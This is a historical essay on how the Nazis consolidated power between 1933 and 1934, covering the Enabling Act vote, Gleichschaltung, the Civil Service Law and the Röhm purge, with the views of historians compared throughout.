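| The Centre and the Bavarian People's Party vote no | 538 | 359 | 353 | Fails |
| The Centre votes no and the 26 missing Social Democrats attend | 564 | 376 | 372 | Fails |
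| The missing Social Democrats and the Communists attend and vote no | 645 | 430 | 444 | Passes |

The coalition and the small parties had 353 votes, six short of what the government needed. Either Catholic party could supply the rest, so the Bavarian People's Party's 19 votes mattered as much as the Centre's 72. If the Centre had voted no and the Bavarian party yes, at least 21 of the 26 missing Social Democrats would have had to attend to defeat the bill. That afternoon the Social Democrats asked the Reichstag to demand the release of ten imprisoned members. The Centre abstained, saying it did not know which of them faced criminal charges, and the request failed. Even if those ten had attended and the Centre had voted no, the bill would have passed, with 372 votes out of 548 when it needed 366.

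*Enabling Act Adopted*, from German History in Documents and Images, puts the government 31 votes short of two-thirds after the exclusion of the Communists, but does not show the calculation. The coalition had 340 votes. It would have been 38 short if all 566 non-Communist members had attended, and it was 19 short with the 538 who did. Excluding the ten imprisoned Social Democrats as well would give 31, because two-thirds of the remaining 556 members is 371. That the figure was calculated this way is a guess, and it may be an error.

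A boycott could also have stopped the bill, but only if the Social Democrats and at least one of the Catholic parties had both stayed away. If only the Social Democrats had stayed away, 444 members would have remained, 12 more than the quorum. If the Bavarian People's Party had joined them, 425 would have remained, which was below the quorum. If the Centre had joined them instead, 372 would have remained, below even Göring's reduced quorum. If the two Catholic parties had stayed away while the Social Democrats attended, 447 members would have been present and the bill would have passed.

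Frick saw that a boycott could deny the Reichstag a quorum, so he proposed a rule change, which the members adopted on 23 March just before Hitler spoke. It let Göring, the presiding officer, exclude members for up to sixty sitting days if they missed a sitting without leave, and anyone he could exclude counted as present. Göring could therefore count boycotters towards the quorum. If the Social Democrats and the Centre had stayed away together, he could have declared 538 members present, and the bill could have passed with 372 votes.

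Schneider considers the rule a plain breach of the constitution, which counted only members who took part in the vote as present. The Nazi member who introduced it said openly that it was meant to make obstruction impossible. Only the Social Democrats opposed it. The Centre voted for it, arguing that another body would decide whether it changed the constitution. In the end Göring did not need the rule, because 94 Social Democrats attended, but by voting for it the Centre had given up the threat of a boycott before the debate on the bill began.

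### Why did the deputies agree?

The sociologist Ivan Ermakoff calls a decision like the Centre's a collective abdication, in which the members of a group give up their own rights or powers. In the Politika article *Abdication and political collapse*, he tests three common explanations against the vote of 23 March and finds each inadequate.

Coercion is the most obvious explanation, but the threat alone does not explain why the Centre gave in and the Social Democrats did not. Nazis had attacked and threatened their opponents for weeks, and on the day of the vote a crowd outside the opera house demanded full powers and threatened trouble. Ermakoff argues that the Social Democrats were in greater danger than the Centre, yet every one of them who attended voted no. He rejects the idea that they had nothing left to lose, since some had considered abstaining in the hope of reaching an understanding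 with the government. Threats can also make people more determined to refuse.

Another explanation is that the deputies misjudged Hitler. Oskar Farny, a Centre member who voted for the Act, claimed after the war that nobody in 1933 could have known where Hitler was heading. Ermakoff disputes this by citing what the party's leaders said at the time. On 12 February Eugen Bolz, the prime minister of Württemberg and a Centre member of the Reichstag, warned that the Nazis believed the state could do anything it liked. In early March Kaas accused them of trying to monopolise Germany for one party. A confidential party memorandum from the same weeks discussed what had happened to the Catholic party in Fascist Italy. Ermakoff thinks the deputies adopted a comforting view of Hitler's intentions mainly to justify a decision they had already made.

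The third explanation is that the Centre had drifted towards authoritarian ideas and was no longer committed to parliamentary democracy. Ermakoff finds this hard to reconcile with how much the decision troubled its members. Friedrich Dessauer, one of the party's deputies, wrote to Brüning four days after the vote that the decision was among the hardest of his life.

Ermakoff's own explanation starts from the uncertainty of most of the deputies. A few, such as the former chancellor Joseph Wirth, firmly opposed the Act, but the others were waiting to see what their colleagues would do, because a few no votes could not defeat the bill. If the 14 Centre members who voted no or abstained in the trial vote had all voted against the bill that evening, it would still have had 430 votes, and they would have exposed themselves to the Nazis without changing the result. All 91 Catholic deputies voting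 together could have defeated it, but none of them could rely on all the others to vote no.

Ermakoff argues that deputies in this position want to do whatever the group does, partly for safety and partly because a shared decision spreads the responsibility. They can reach agreement in two ways. Some may commit themselves openly, which persuades a few more, who then persuade others. Or members may work out from private conversations and public events what the group is likely to do, and act accordingly. According to the diary of Clara Siebert, a Centre deputy, Kaas told the party's members that nobody could bear the responsibility for an individual vote and that the decision had to be "depersonalised".

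Ermakoff names Morsey and Karl Dietrich Bracher among the historians who emphasise Nazi pressure. The letters Morsey prints support this view. Bolz wrote to his wife on 21 March that whatever the party did would be disastrous, and he wrote the next day that its predicament would probably force it to agree. A member of the Bavarian People's Party compared voting for the Act to signing his own death sentence, and expected the Nazis to use force if they did not get it.

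The Social Democrats' refusal is also weaker evidence against this view than Ermakoff suggests, because the two parties faced different choices as well as different levels of danger. Hitler offered the Centre protection for its civil servants, schools and churches in return for its votes, but told the Social Democrats he did not want theirs. Fear could therefore push the Centre towards a deal he never offered the Social Democrats.

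Other historians stress what the Church stood to gain. Klaus Scholder argued that Hitler also promised a concordat, a treaty between Germany and the Vatican, which Church leaders had sought for years. Kaas was close to Cardinal Pacelli, who handled the Vatican's foreign relations, and left for Rome the day after the vote to explore an agreement. According to the minutes of 22 March, Kaas told Hitler that schools, relations between church and state, and concordats mattered greatly to the party. But the party's written demands covered only the treaties that individual German states had already made with the churches. Hitler may still have promised a national concordat orally, and Schneider left the question open in 1953.

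Catholic interests explain Kaas's demands better than they explain why he settled for so little. He had no written guarantee when he announced his party's support, and Brüning had warned that morning that nothing secured Hitler's promises. Many deputies seem to have thought that the government would take the powers anyway, and that by refusing they would only lose whatever protection the promises offered.

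The trial vote also limits how much Ermakoff's theory can explain. That afternoon, 57 of the 71 deputies taking part supported the Act before the party had agreed to vote as one. They may have been following what they expected their colleagues to do, as he suggests, but fear and the hope of protecting Catholic institutions would have produced the same result. His account is most convincing for the other 14, none of whom voted against the Act that evening.

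## How were the states, parties, unions and civil service brought under control?

By the time the Enabling Act passed, the Nazis ran every state government, more than half of which they had taken over in the previous two weeks. This was part of what they called *Gleichschaltung*, or "coordination", a term from electrical engineering for putting several switches on one circuit. In politics it meant bringing states, parties, unions, public offices and private associations under Nazi control.

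The Nazis used a similar method each time, in which SA men put pressure on an institution locally, the government intervened in the name of order, and a law made the result permanent. *Ausnahmerecht, gewalt und selbstgleichschaltung* (Ziemann and Rossol, 2023) describes the takeover of the states and towns as a combination of pressure from above and violence from below.

| Target | Local pressure | Action by the government | Confirming law |
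|---|---|---|---|
| State governments | SA marches and occupied town halls, March 1933 | Commissioners take over | State laws of 31 March and 7 April 1933 |
| Civil service | Party groups drive out mayors and officials | The interior ministry takes charge of dismissals | Civil Service Law of 7 April 1933 |
| Trade unions | Raids on union offices from March | Nationwide seizure on 2 May | Law on the Trustees of Labour, 19 May 1933 |
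| Parties | Arrests and beatings | Ban on the Social Democrats, 22 June | One-party law of 14 July 1933 |

### Bavaria, 9 March 1933

When Hitler became chancellor, Nazis headed four of Germany's 17 state governments, and entering the national government also gave them influence over Prussia. Between 8 and 18 March, Nazi commissioners or Nazi-led governments took over nine more states. Hitler expected the most resistance from Bavaria, the second largest state. Its prime minister, Heinrich Held of the Catholic Bavarian People's Party, had led a caretaker government without a majority since 1930.

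Held had watched Papen remove the Prussian government in 1932 and tried to protect his own from removal. According to Historisches Lexikon Bayerns' *The “Machtergreifung”*, his government obtained an assurance from Hindenburg that no commissioner was planned for Bavaria. It also acted firmly against the Communists, to deny Hitler a pretext for intervening. Some conservatives wanted to put the former crown prince, Rupprecht, at the head of the state, but Held set conditions that amounted to a refusal.

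In the national election of 5 March, the Nazis won 43.1% of the vote in Bavaria and Held's party won 27.2%. The result did not legally affect who governed the state, but Held's cabinet then agreed to seek a coalition with the Nazis. Hitler appeared to support the idea while he was in Berlin planning the next steps with Ernst Röhm, the leader of the SA, and Adolf Wagner, the Nazi Party's regional leader in Munich.

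At midday on 9 March, while the SA held a mass demonstration in Munich, Röhm, Wagner and Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, called on Held. They said the situation was unsettled and demanded that he appoint Franz von Epp, a retired general and Nazi member of the Reichstag, as state commissioner. Held's cabinet refused and offered a coalition instead. It asked Berlin for help and tried to persuade the army in Munich to intervene, without success. The delegation returned in the afternoon with Epp, and Held's government refused again.

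Frick had already ordered Epp's appointment as national commissioner before the Nazis in Munich received the second refusal, supposedly without the knowledge of Hitler or Hindenburg. The official telegram reached Held's government at 8.45 that evening. Frick acted under section 2 of the Reichstag Fire Decree, which applied to states that failed to keep order, but the threat to order in Munich that day came from the SA men whose leaders were demanding a commissioner. Epp declared that his appointment did not mean stripping Bavaria of its power (Ziegler 2004, *Hitler und Bayern*).

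Epp's formal powers were limited to keeping order, and Held's government was still in office, but Epp immediately put his own commissioners into the ministries. Held left for Switzerland on 15 March, citing his health, and the next day Epp took over the government without regard for legal procedure. Himmler received control of the political police, and Röhm placed SA commissioners in the government and district offices. A week after the SA demonstration, Nazis held all the positions from which anyone could have challenged Epp's appointment.

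It is still unclear how closely Munich and Berlin coordinated that day. Historisches Lexikon Bayerns raises the question of why Röhm's delegation first demanded a commissioner appointed by the state when Berlin was already preparing to appoint one itself. The delegation and Berlin may have been working from different plans. Either plan would have put Epp in charge, and Held's refusal to appoint him did not stop Berlin from doing so.

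### The state laws of 31 March and 7 April

On 31 March the cabinet used the Enabling Act to pass the first law on the coordination of the states. The law dissolved every state parliament except Prussia's, which voters had just elected, and redistributed the seats according to each state's vote in the national election, leaving out the Communists. In Bavaria, which had last elected a state parliament in 1932, this gave the Nazis and their conservative allies 56 of 103 seats. The law also let state governments legislate without their parliaments. Bavaria's parliament passed its own enabling act at the end of April, against the votes of the Social Democrats, and never met again.

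The second law, of 7 April, put a Reich governor over each state. The president appointed the governors on the chancellor's proposal. They could appoint and dismiss state governments, dissolve parliaments and issue state laws. Epp became governor of Bavaria. In Prussia the law gave the governor's powers to Hitler himself, and Göring became prime minister a few days later. Papen lost his post as commissioner for Prussia, which the conservatives had seen in January as one of their main safeguards. Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *April 1933* describes this law as completing the dissolution of the federal structure, though the state parliaments survived in name for another nine months.

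### The Civil Service Law

SA and SS men occupied town halls, arrested court officials and forced mayors to resign. Party members wanted the vacant jobs. Mommsen (1966), in *Die „Wiederherstellung des Berufsbeamtentums“*, shows that this also became a problem for the government. Most of the dismissals had no legal basis, so many officials applied for their pensions while the towns also had to pay their replacements. The interior ministry feared that the purges would spread to the state administration and leave it unable to function.

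The conservatives in the cabinet tried to shape the law on dismissing civil servants. On 25 March Papen circulated a draft by Johannes Popitz, the acting Prussian finance minister. According to Mommsen's reconstruction, it would have let the authorities retire any official without giving a reason, but only on a full pension and only until the end of June. Papen invited the ministers to discuss it, then cancelled the meeting the same day because Frick's ministry had taken over the drafting. Mommsen calls this Papen's last legislative initiative. Frick's version added provisions aimed explicitly at Jews and Communists.

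The cabinet passed the Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service on 7 April. Its main provisions, in the translation published as German History in Documents and Images' *Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service (April 7, 1933)*, were these:

| Paragraph | Who could lose their post |
|---|---|
| 2 | Officials appointed since November 1918 without the usual training |
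| 3 | Officials "of non-Aryan descent", who had to retire |
| 4 | Officials whose political past gave no guarantee of unreserved support for the "national state" |
| 6 | Anyone, to simplify the administration, provided the post stayed empty |

Paragraph 5 allowed the authorities to transfer officials to lower posts, and paragraph 7 ruled out appeals. Under the rules for paragraph 3, one Jewish grandparent was enough, whatever the official's own religion. Hindenburg insisted on exempting those who had been officials since before the First World War, had fought at the front, or had lost a father or son in the war. *Das „Berufsbeamtengesetz“ und seine Umsetzung* explains that paragraph 4 was directed mainly at Social Democrats, and to some extent at members of the State Party and the Centre. An ordinance of 6 May confirmed that the law also covered judges, schoolteachers and professors. Another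 law of 7 April allowed the authorities to disbar Jewish lawyers.

Most officials kept their jobs. The Prussian justice administration removed 420 of its 6,560 judges, prosecutors and ministry officials (6.4%), according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service*. Of these, 128 (2.0% of the total staff) were removed as Jews, 100 (1.5%) as politically unreliable and 192 (2.9%) to simplify the administration. In *The Coming of the Third Reich*, Evans puts the share removed across the whole civil service at between 1 and 2%, but puts political and racial dismissals among senior officials in Prussia at 12.5%.

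These small shares understate the law's effect. Older rules already let a government suspend officials in political posts, and Mommsen notes that the Nazis had largely used them to fill the leading positions before April. The new law put about 1.5 million officials, and at least as many other public employees, at risk of losing their jobs during mass unemployment. Hanns Seel, who drafted it, said on 20 April that the ministry did not mean to reopen hundreds of thousands of cases, but the authorities eventually had to check everyone, including manual workers.

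The law also suited Frick, who wanted his ministry, not local party offices, to control the purge and decide who stayed. Seel argued that anyone cleared under the law should be left alone. The government needed these officials because the Nazis had few qualified people of their own.

Violence against Jews also moved from local action to national measures. SA men began boycotting Jewish shops in the Ruhr in March, and the party leadership turned this into a nationwide boycott on 1 April. The Civil Service Law, the first national law directed against Jews, came six days later. Ziemann and Rossol point out that the Nazis did not need antisemitic violence to secure power. Its purpose was to humiliate Jews in public, and the boycott openly divided the population into Jews and non-Jews.

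### The unions and the parties

The Social Democratic unions were the largest organisations still outside Nazi control, with around 3.5 million members in 1932. By 25 March 1933 SA men had attacked union offices in some 45 towns. The union leaders, who had decided against a general strike, tried to save their organisations by distancing themselves from the Social Democratic Party. When the government made 1 May a paid public holiday, which the labour movement had long demanded, the leaders told their members to take part.

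In his diary on 17 April 1933, Joseph Goebbels recorded the plan to hold a huge celebration on 1 May and occupy the union offices on 2 May. He expected trouble for a few days at most. On the morning of 2 May, SA and SS men occupied the offices, confiscated the unions' money and arrested their leaders. In Duisburg they beat four union officials to death. The other unions soon submitted or dissolved. Robert Ley, a senior party official, set up the German Labour Front, which took in employers as well as workers. From 19 May, government trustees set wages in place of collective bargaining. Schmid notes in *Die Machtergreifung*, a review of a major history of the takeover, that almost all the trustees came from employers' associations.

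Unlike the attacks on the town halls, the seizure of the unions took place on a date set in Berlin. Goebbels wrote that once the Nazis controlled the unions, the other parties and organisations would not be able to hold out much longer.

Frick banned the Social Democrats from all political activity on 22 June. The police had already seized the party's assets, and some of its leaders had fled abroad. The government then needed no further bans, because the other parties dissolved themselves within two weeks:

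| Date | Party |
|---|---|
| 27 June | German National People's Party |
| 28 June | German State Party |
| 4 July | Bavarian People's Party and German People's Party |
| 5 July | Centre Party |

The parties that had voted for the Enabling Act outlasted the Social Democrats by at most thirteen days. Hugenberg's party had given the coalition its majority in March, but Hitler no longer needed a majority to pass laws. Hugenberg resigned from the cabinet at the end of June, giving up the ministries that were supposed to make him economic dictator. Himmler's police arrested leading members of the Bavarian People's Party shortly before it dissolved. The Centre dissolved itself while the Vatican was completing its concordat with Germany, which barred priests from party politics and left Catholic politicians with little reason to expect help from Rome.

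On 14 July the cabinet declared the Nazi Party the only political party in Germany and made it a crime to maintain or found another. The election on 12 November, held alongside a referendum on leaving the League of Nations, offered voters only a single Nazi list. Officially, 92% of voters backed the list. About 3.4 million handed in invalid ballots, the only way to vote against it.

This election also ended the state parliaments. Under the law of 31 March, they were dissolved automatically whenever the Reichstag was, and when Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag on 14 October, nobody called new state elections. On 30 January 1934 the new Reichstag unanimously passed a law that abolished the state parliaments, transferred the states' sovereignty to the national government and let the cabinet make new constitutional law. The states survived as administrative districts. On 14 February the cabinet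 abolished the Reichsrat, which the Enabling Act had expressly protected.

### How many people did the Nazis detain?

Ziemann and Rossol estimate that the Nazis detained more than 80,000 people in 1933, and that at least 500, perhaps twice as many, were murdered or died of mistreatment. Evans estimates that more than 100,000 were sent to camps by the summer. The two totals are hard to reconcile because the SA kept few records and many prisoners were released and arrested again. The authorities counted just under 27,000 people in protective custody at the end of July, but this count covers a single day and is compatible with either total.

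The arrests fell most heavily on the Communists. Between the end of February and April, police and SA arrested 8,000 party functionaries in the Rhineland and the Ruhr, 3,000 in Bavaria, 1,500 Communists in Berlin and 1,400 in the district of Halle. The Communists had prepared to work underground but failed to protect even their own members, which demoralised the rest of the labour movement.

In early March the head of Berlin's political police, Rudolf Diels, admitted that his men no longer had access to the places where the SA held and tortured prisoners. Official concentration camps opened the same month, including Dachau, which Himmler established near Munich. Newspapers reported on the camps, partly to frighten opponents and partly to show that the government was dealing with its enemies.

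The Nazi leadership found SA violence useful but could not fully control it. In late June 1933, after a Social Democrat in the Berlin district of Köpenick shot three SA men in self-defence, SA units abducted and tortured up to 500 people. At least 23 died. The killings frightened the middle-class public as well as the left. In early July Hitler announced that the revolution was over and called for moderation, but many SA men wanted the revolution to continue.

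### Voluntary alignment

Choirs and professional associations often brought themselves into line with the regime, which Germans called *Selbstgleichschaltung*, or self-coordination. The government could not have taken over every one of them by force. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Gleichschaltung* quotes Hitler as saying that everything was going "much faster than we ever dared to hope".

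The Nazi Party had about 850,000 members at the end of January 1933 and around 2.5 million when it stopped admitting new ones in early May. About two-thirds of those members had joined in the previous three months, most of them after the March election. Longstanding members mocked the newcomers as the "March fallen", after the people killed in the revolution of March 1848. Many were officials and teachers who hoped that a party card would protect their jobs, so the rise in membership is a poor measure of conviction.

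Some organisations expelled people before any law required it. On 24 March the head of the main doctors' associations placed them under the leader of the Nazi Doctors' League. On 9 April fourteen football clubs in southern Germany, among them Bayern Munich, offered to help the new government, in particular by removing Jews from sports clubs, although the Civil Service Law issued two days earlier did not apply to them. The national federation of women's associations instead dissolved itself on 15 May. Gertrud Bäumer, a former chairwoman and left-liberal politician who had publicly criticised the Nazis before 1933, said it did not matter whether the state in which women had to find their place was parliamentary, democratic or fascist.

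Support was strongest among churchgoing Protestants. Most pastors saw 1933 as a national and religious revival that would suppress godless socialism. Martin Niemöller, who later helped found the Protestant opposition to Nazi church policy, voted for the party for the first time on 5 March. In church elections on 23 July, the pro-Nazi German Christians won large majorities in nearly all of the 28 regional churches. In the universities, most professors and students had rejected the Republic long before Hitler took office. Drawing on a study of Tübingen, Ziemann and Rossol distinguish professors who misjudged the Nazis' aims from others, many of them scientists, who offered their expertise in fields such as "racial hygiene". A smaller group tried to stay out of politics.

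The diary of Luise Solmitz, a former teacher in Hamburg, shows how this looked to a conservative supporter. She had voted Nazi in 1930 but returned to Hugenberg's party in 1932. In February 1933 she found a torchlight parade uplifting, and one of Hitler's radio speeches moved her to tears. On 8 April she wrote that she felt extremely comfortable under the dictatorship. Her view later became somewhat less favourable, when her husband's Jewish ancestry began to matter.

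William Sheridan Allen's *The Nazi Seizure of Power* (1965) follows the process in Northeim, a town of about 10,000 people in central Germany. Northeim had many clubs, often divided by class. The Nazis dissolved the workers' clubs, merged others and insisted on Nazi majorities on the committees of the rest. Allen found that people then lost interest in going because they could no longer talk freely there. Neighbours also spread fear by warning one another to be careful and passing on rumours of arrests, so a few arrests could silence many people. Allen concluded that national leaders made the Nazi revolution possible, but that local party members carried it out in hundreds of towns like Northeim.

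Enthusiasm is hard to separate from caution in these cases. Solmitz and many Protestants welcomed Hitler's government within days of his appointment, before the mass arrests and the purge of the civil service. The rush to join the party and most of the changes in clubs came later, when refusing had become risky. Violence and approval also reinforced each other. Ziemann and Rossol observe that the middle-class public and press largely accepted the SA's attacks because the victims were Communists and Social Democrats, whom they also regarded as enemies.

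### Bracher's stages and later revisions

In 1960 Bracher, Wolfgang Sauer and Gerhard Schulz published the first comprehensive account of the takeover, the book that Schmid reviewed. Bracher wrote about the conquest of power, Schulz about the construction of the one-party state, and Sauer about the army, the SA and the SS.

In Bracher's outline, the opening weeks of testing ended with the Reichstag Fire Decree of 28 February. The Nazis then used the decree to take over the states and obtain the Enabling Act. Next they eliminated the unions and parties, ending with the one-party law in July. In the last stage, up to August 1934, they brought the remaining independent forces under Hitler's control. Bracher placed the decisive break at the decree rather than the Enabling Act because the decree had already destroyed the rule of law and legalised terror. The Bavarian case supports him, since Frick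 removed Held's government under the decree two weeks before the Reichstag voted on the Enabling Act.

Later historians mostly kept this chronology but questioned how deliberate the steps were. Mommsen describes the Civil Service Law as one of a series of ad hoc decisions whose consequences the government did not foresee. He thinks the same of the Reichstag Fire Decree, whose full usefulness the Nazi leaders recognised only gradually. Hans-Ulrich Wehler calls the takeover of the states a strategy for removing opponents from power, with much improvisation. Sauer, by contrast, had thought the combination of pressure from Berlin and terror in the streets was well organised.

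More recent work also gives ordinary Germans a larger role. Bracher had already remarked on how quickly intellectuals identified with the regime. Ziemann and Rossol extend the point to much of the Protestant middle class and argue that without this support the one-party state would have come more slowly and met more friction. However, Longerich's *Unwillige Volksgenossen* (2025) challenges the view, now common in textbooks, that most Germans agreed with the regime. In March 1933, most voters had still voted for parties other than the Nazis.

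## Why did Hitler kill allies in June 1934, and what did Hindenburg's death complete?

By the start of 1934 no party, parliament or state government could obstruct Hitler, but President Hindenburg still had the power to dismiss him. Kellerhoff (2024), in *»Röhm-Putsch!« 1934*, considers Hindenburg the only person who could have removed Hitler, if anyone could. Hindenburg was also supreme commander of the army, which the Nazis did not yet control. The conservatives around Papen had neither troops nor votes, but the president still listened to them.

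Hindenburg was 86 and in failing health. Hitler wanted to take over the presidency when Hindenburg died, and for that he needed the generals' goodwill, which the SA was putting at risk.

### What Röhm wanted

In June 1933 the SA's leader, Röhm, wrote that the SA and SS would not let the German revolution fall asleep or allow others to betray it halfway. After Hitler declared the revolution over in July, the SA began to lose what it had gained. The government disbanded the auxiliary police in August, and in October Göring closed the SA's camps in Prussia. Local party leaders had become mayors and district heads, but many SA men were still out of work.

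Röhm responded by expanding the SA. According to Longerich's *Abrechnung*, it grew from about 430,000 men at the start of 1933 to between 4 and 4.5 million by mid-1934, mainly by absorbing the Stahlhelm and other veterans' leagues and by taking in young men who hoped membership would help their careers. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Röhm Purge* gives a lower figure of nearly three million, still almost thirty times the 100,000 men the Treaty of Versailles allowed the army. Longerich estimates that fewer than 30% of SA men belonged to the Nazi Party.

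Röhm wanted to turn the SA into a people's militia. Krausnick's *Der 30. Juni 1934* (1954) sets out the plan as Blomberg, the defence minister, described it. The SA would take charge of national defence. The army would train men and officers and hand them over to the SA, and army generals would become advisers to SA leaders. Very little evidence survives from Röhm's circle, so this account depends heavily on Blomberg, his chief opponent. Soldiers repeated a slogan attributed to Röhm, that the grey rock must sink in the brown flood, though nobody has shown that he coined it.

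Hitler had good reasons to side with the army. He wanted to rearm, and only professional officers knew how to build a modern force. He had promised Hindenburg that the army would remain the country's only armed force. A militia of millions would also have alarmed France and Britain while Germany was still weak. When Röhm joined the cabinet in December 1933, the French ambassador complained, and Hitler assured the British ambassador that the SA was comparable to the Salvation Army.

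On 28 February 1934 Hitler called the army's commanders and the senior SA leaders together in Berlin. He told them that a militia could not defend Germany and that he would build a new army on the existing one. Blomberg and Röhm signed an agreement that limited the SA to political education, training before and after military service, and some help guarding the eastern border, all under army supervision. At the frosty breakfast that followed, Röhm shook Blomberg's hand. After the officers had left, he reportedly called Hitler a ridiculous corporal and said the agreement did not bind the SA.

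Viktor Lutze, an SA leader who was present, reported these remarks to Hitler. By Lutze's account, Hitler answered that they must let the matter ripen. Lutze told this story after he had replaced Röhm, when he had good reason to make Röhm look disloyal, but several other witnesses described similar insults.

By April 1934, Blomberg and his closest aide, General Walter von Reichenau, already wanted Hitler to succeed Hindenburg, and Hitler already wanted to keep the army on his side. Some histories say they made a pact that month during a cruise on the battleship *Deutschland*, with the generals promising Hitler the presidency if he removed Röhm. Krausnick thinks this is too simple, since neither side needed a formal bargain, though Hitler would have ruined their understanding if he had supported Röhm.

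### The "second revolution"

Many ordinary SA men cared less about a militia than about jobs and the party's promises to the poor. They spoke of a "second revolution" against big business, the old elites and the officials who had benefited from the first. In *Between Gleichschaltung and Revolution*, Brown quotes an SA man in Cologne who complained that the party had promised to abolish banks and department stores within a day of taking power. On 1 May 1934, SA units in Bremen fought the police and smashed the windows of the Karstadt department store. A French journalist estimated in June that there had been at least sixty SA revolts in three months.

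Much of this evidence comes from informants working for the exiled Social Democrats and the underground Communists, who were looking for signs that the regime was weakening. But the SA's own intelligence service recorded similar complaints.

Röhm encouraged this mood without turning it into a plan. In May he told his adjutant that if people wanted to be rid of him, he would return to Bolivia, where he had once been a military instructor. On 7 June he went to Bad Wiessee, a spa south of Munich, to recover from an illness. The next day the SA announced that its men would go on leave for all of July. In his proclamation, Röhm warned that the "enemies of the SA" would get an answer at the proper time, and he did not mention Hitler.

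Hitler did little to restrain Röhm. He often seemed to favour Röhm's requests for more men, then sent him to the finance minister, whose refusal he could count on. He also let the SA go on buying weapons. Krausnick thinks Hitler did this deliberately, to give the army time to become convinced that the SA was dangerous. But Krausnick also thinks Hitler hoped for months that Röhm would give way, so his passivity could have come from indecision.

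### Papen's speech at Marburg

On 17 June Papen gave a speech at the University of Marburg attacking the government he served as vice-chancellor. Edgar Jung, a conservative writer on his staff, had written it, and Papen first saw the text on the way there. He told his audience of about 600 that one-party rule could only be a transitional stage, that the controlled press had lost its purpose, and that the government should stop treating critics as enemies. JTA, a Jewish news agency, called it the boldest criticism of Hitler so far by a member of his government. Goebbels stopped the newspapers from printing it, but a radio station had already broadcast it and copies circulated.

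According to Krausnick, Herbert von Bose, a senior official in Papen's office, was preparing some kind of action beyond a speech, with the help of sympathetic officers, but the evidence for exactly what he intended is thin. Kellerhoff similarly says that Röhm had no plan for a coup but that people close to the chancellery were toying with the idea of one. The SA's unruliness would have given Hindenburg a reason to act, and if they had persuaded him to do so, the army might have obeyed him.

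Bose and his friends did not use the opportunity. According to a newspaper report reprinted in *1934. Goebbels Says Government Should Have Put Critics "Behind Bars"* (2017), Goebbels told a cheering crowd on 21 June that the government should have put its "gentlemen" critics behind bars, then chatted with Papen over tea. A few days later the police arrested Jung. Press Association's *German Cauldron* reported that he scrawled "Secret Police!" on a bathroom wall, which was his family's only clue to where he had gone.

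Also on 21 June, Hitler visited Hindenburg at Neudeck, his estate in East Prussia. According to many histories, Blomberg met Hitler there and warned him that Hindenburg would declare martial law and let the army take over unless the tension ended. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum attributes the threat to the army's leaders. Krausnick mentions no such ultimatum, and he complains that two leading British historians of his day relied partly on apocryphal literature. He doubts that Hitler needed much pressure. Blomberg told his commanders on 5 July that Hitler had been determined to act for weeks and that only the date was undecided. If Hindenburg or the generals did threaten martial law, the threat probably affected the timing more than the decision.

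### 30 June to 2 July

Röhm's rivals in the party had been preparing since April, when Himmler took over the Prussian secret police, the Gestapo, with Reinhard Heydrich as his deputy. Heydrich also ran the party's intelligence service, and his men drew up lists of people to arrest or shoot. In the last week of June, he and Himmler told regional SS leaders that the SA was about to revolt.

The same story reached the army through several channels. On 26 June the head of military intelligence found on his desk a copy of an order from Röhm to arm the SA as fast as possible. Its distribution list included Himmler and Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy in the party, whom Röhm was unlikely to tell about a coup. A day or two later Sepp Dietrich, who commanded Hitler's SS guard, asked an army department head for extra weapons and showed him a list of people the SA supposedly meant to kill. General Werner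 von Fritsch, the army's commander, was first on the list, and the department head was seventh.

The deception nearly failed in Silesia. Edmund Heines, the SA leader there, gave the regional army commander his word that he was not planning an attack. The commander flew to Berlin and told Fritsch that someone seemed to be setting the army and the SA against each other. Fritsch sent for Reichenau, who replied that this might be true, but it was too late.

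Hitler arranged by telephone for Röhm to gather the SA leaders at Bad Wiessee on 30 June, the day before their leave began. Röhm took no extra precautions, and men planning a coup would hardly have left their units to meet at a remote spa. On the night of 29 June, groups of SA men, alarmed by rumours that the army was about to move against them, marched through Munich. One rally ended with cheers for both Hitler and Röhm. The local Nazi leader sent the men home without difficulty, but Hitler treated the marches as a mutiny.

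Hitler landed in Munich around half past four in the morning and drove to Bad Wiessee without waiting for Dietrich's men. Around a quarter to seven, he burst into Röhm's room and told him he was under arrest. Röhm got dressed, sat down in the lobby and ordered coffee. Around ten o'clock, Goebbels telephoned Göring with the code word to begin the purge in Berlin.

SS men did most of the killing, with help from the police. The army provided weapons, let them use its barracks, and supplied trucks to carry Dietrich's company towards Bad Wiessee. An army company with machine guns cordoned off the party's headquarters in Munich. Shortly after midday, SS men in plain clothes shot and killed Kurt von Schleicher, Hitler's predecessor as chancellor, and his wife at their home. That evening an SS squad shot six SA leaders in the yard of Stadelheim prison in Munich. Hitler hesitated until the next day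 over whether to have Röhm killed. When Röhm refused to kill himself, Theodor Eicke, the commandant of Dachau, and another SS officer shot him in his cell. Hitler ordered an end to the killings early on 2 July.

The victims outside the SA included many people who had little to do with Röhm:

| Victim | Why the Nazis had reason to kill him |
|---|---|
| Kurt von Schleicher | A former chancellor and general who still criticised the Nazis in private |
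| Ferdinand von Bredow | A general and close associate of Schleicher |
| Edgar Jung and Herbert von Bose | Members of Papen's staff |
| Erich Klausener | A leading Catholic layman |
| Gregor Strasser | A former Nazi leader who had negotiated with Schleicher in 1932 |
| Gustav von Kahr | The Bavarian leader who refused to support the putsch of 1923 |

Papen survived under house arrest, probably because Hindenburg was fond of him. In *The Nature of the Third Reich*, Evans calls the events a "double putsch" because Hitler struck at the SA and the conservatives together. If he had attacked only the SA, he would have depended more on the conservatives, who hoped to profit from his quarrel with it. Krausnick regards the killing of these opponents as the most revealing part of the affair, because no story about an SA revolt could explain it.

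### How many people died?

Hitler told the Reichstag on 13 July that 77 people had died. A book that German exiles published in Paris later that year put the total at 401 but named only 116, and some later estimates reached 1,000. Historians have now identified 90 victims by name. The Holocaust Museum estimates that the true number is probably around 100.

The estimates differ widely because the killers destroyed most of their records, and the SS threatened its men with death if they talked. Much of what historians know comes from West German trials in the 1950s, when prosecutors could still question witnesses. The exiles had to work from rumours and newspaper reports, so their total deserves less weight than the list of names. The police also took more than 1,100 people into protective custody, and most survived.

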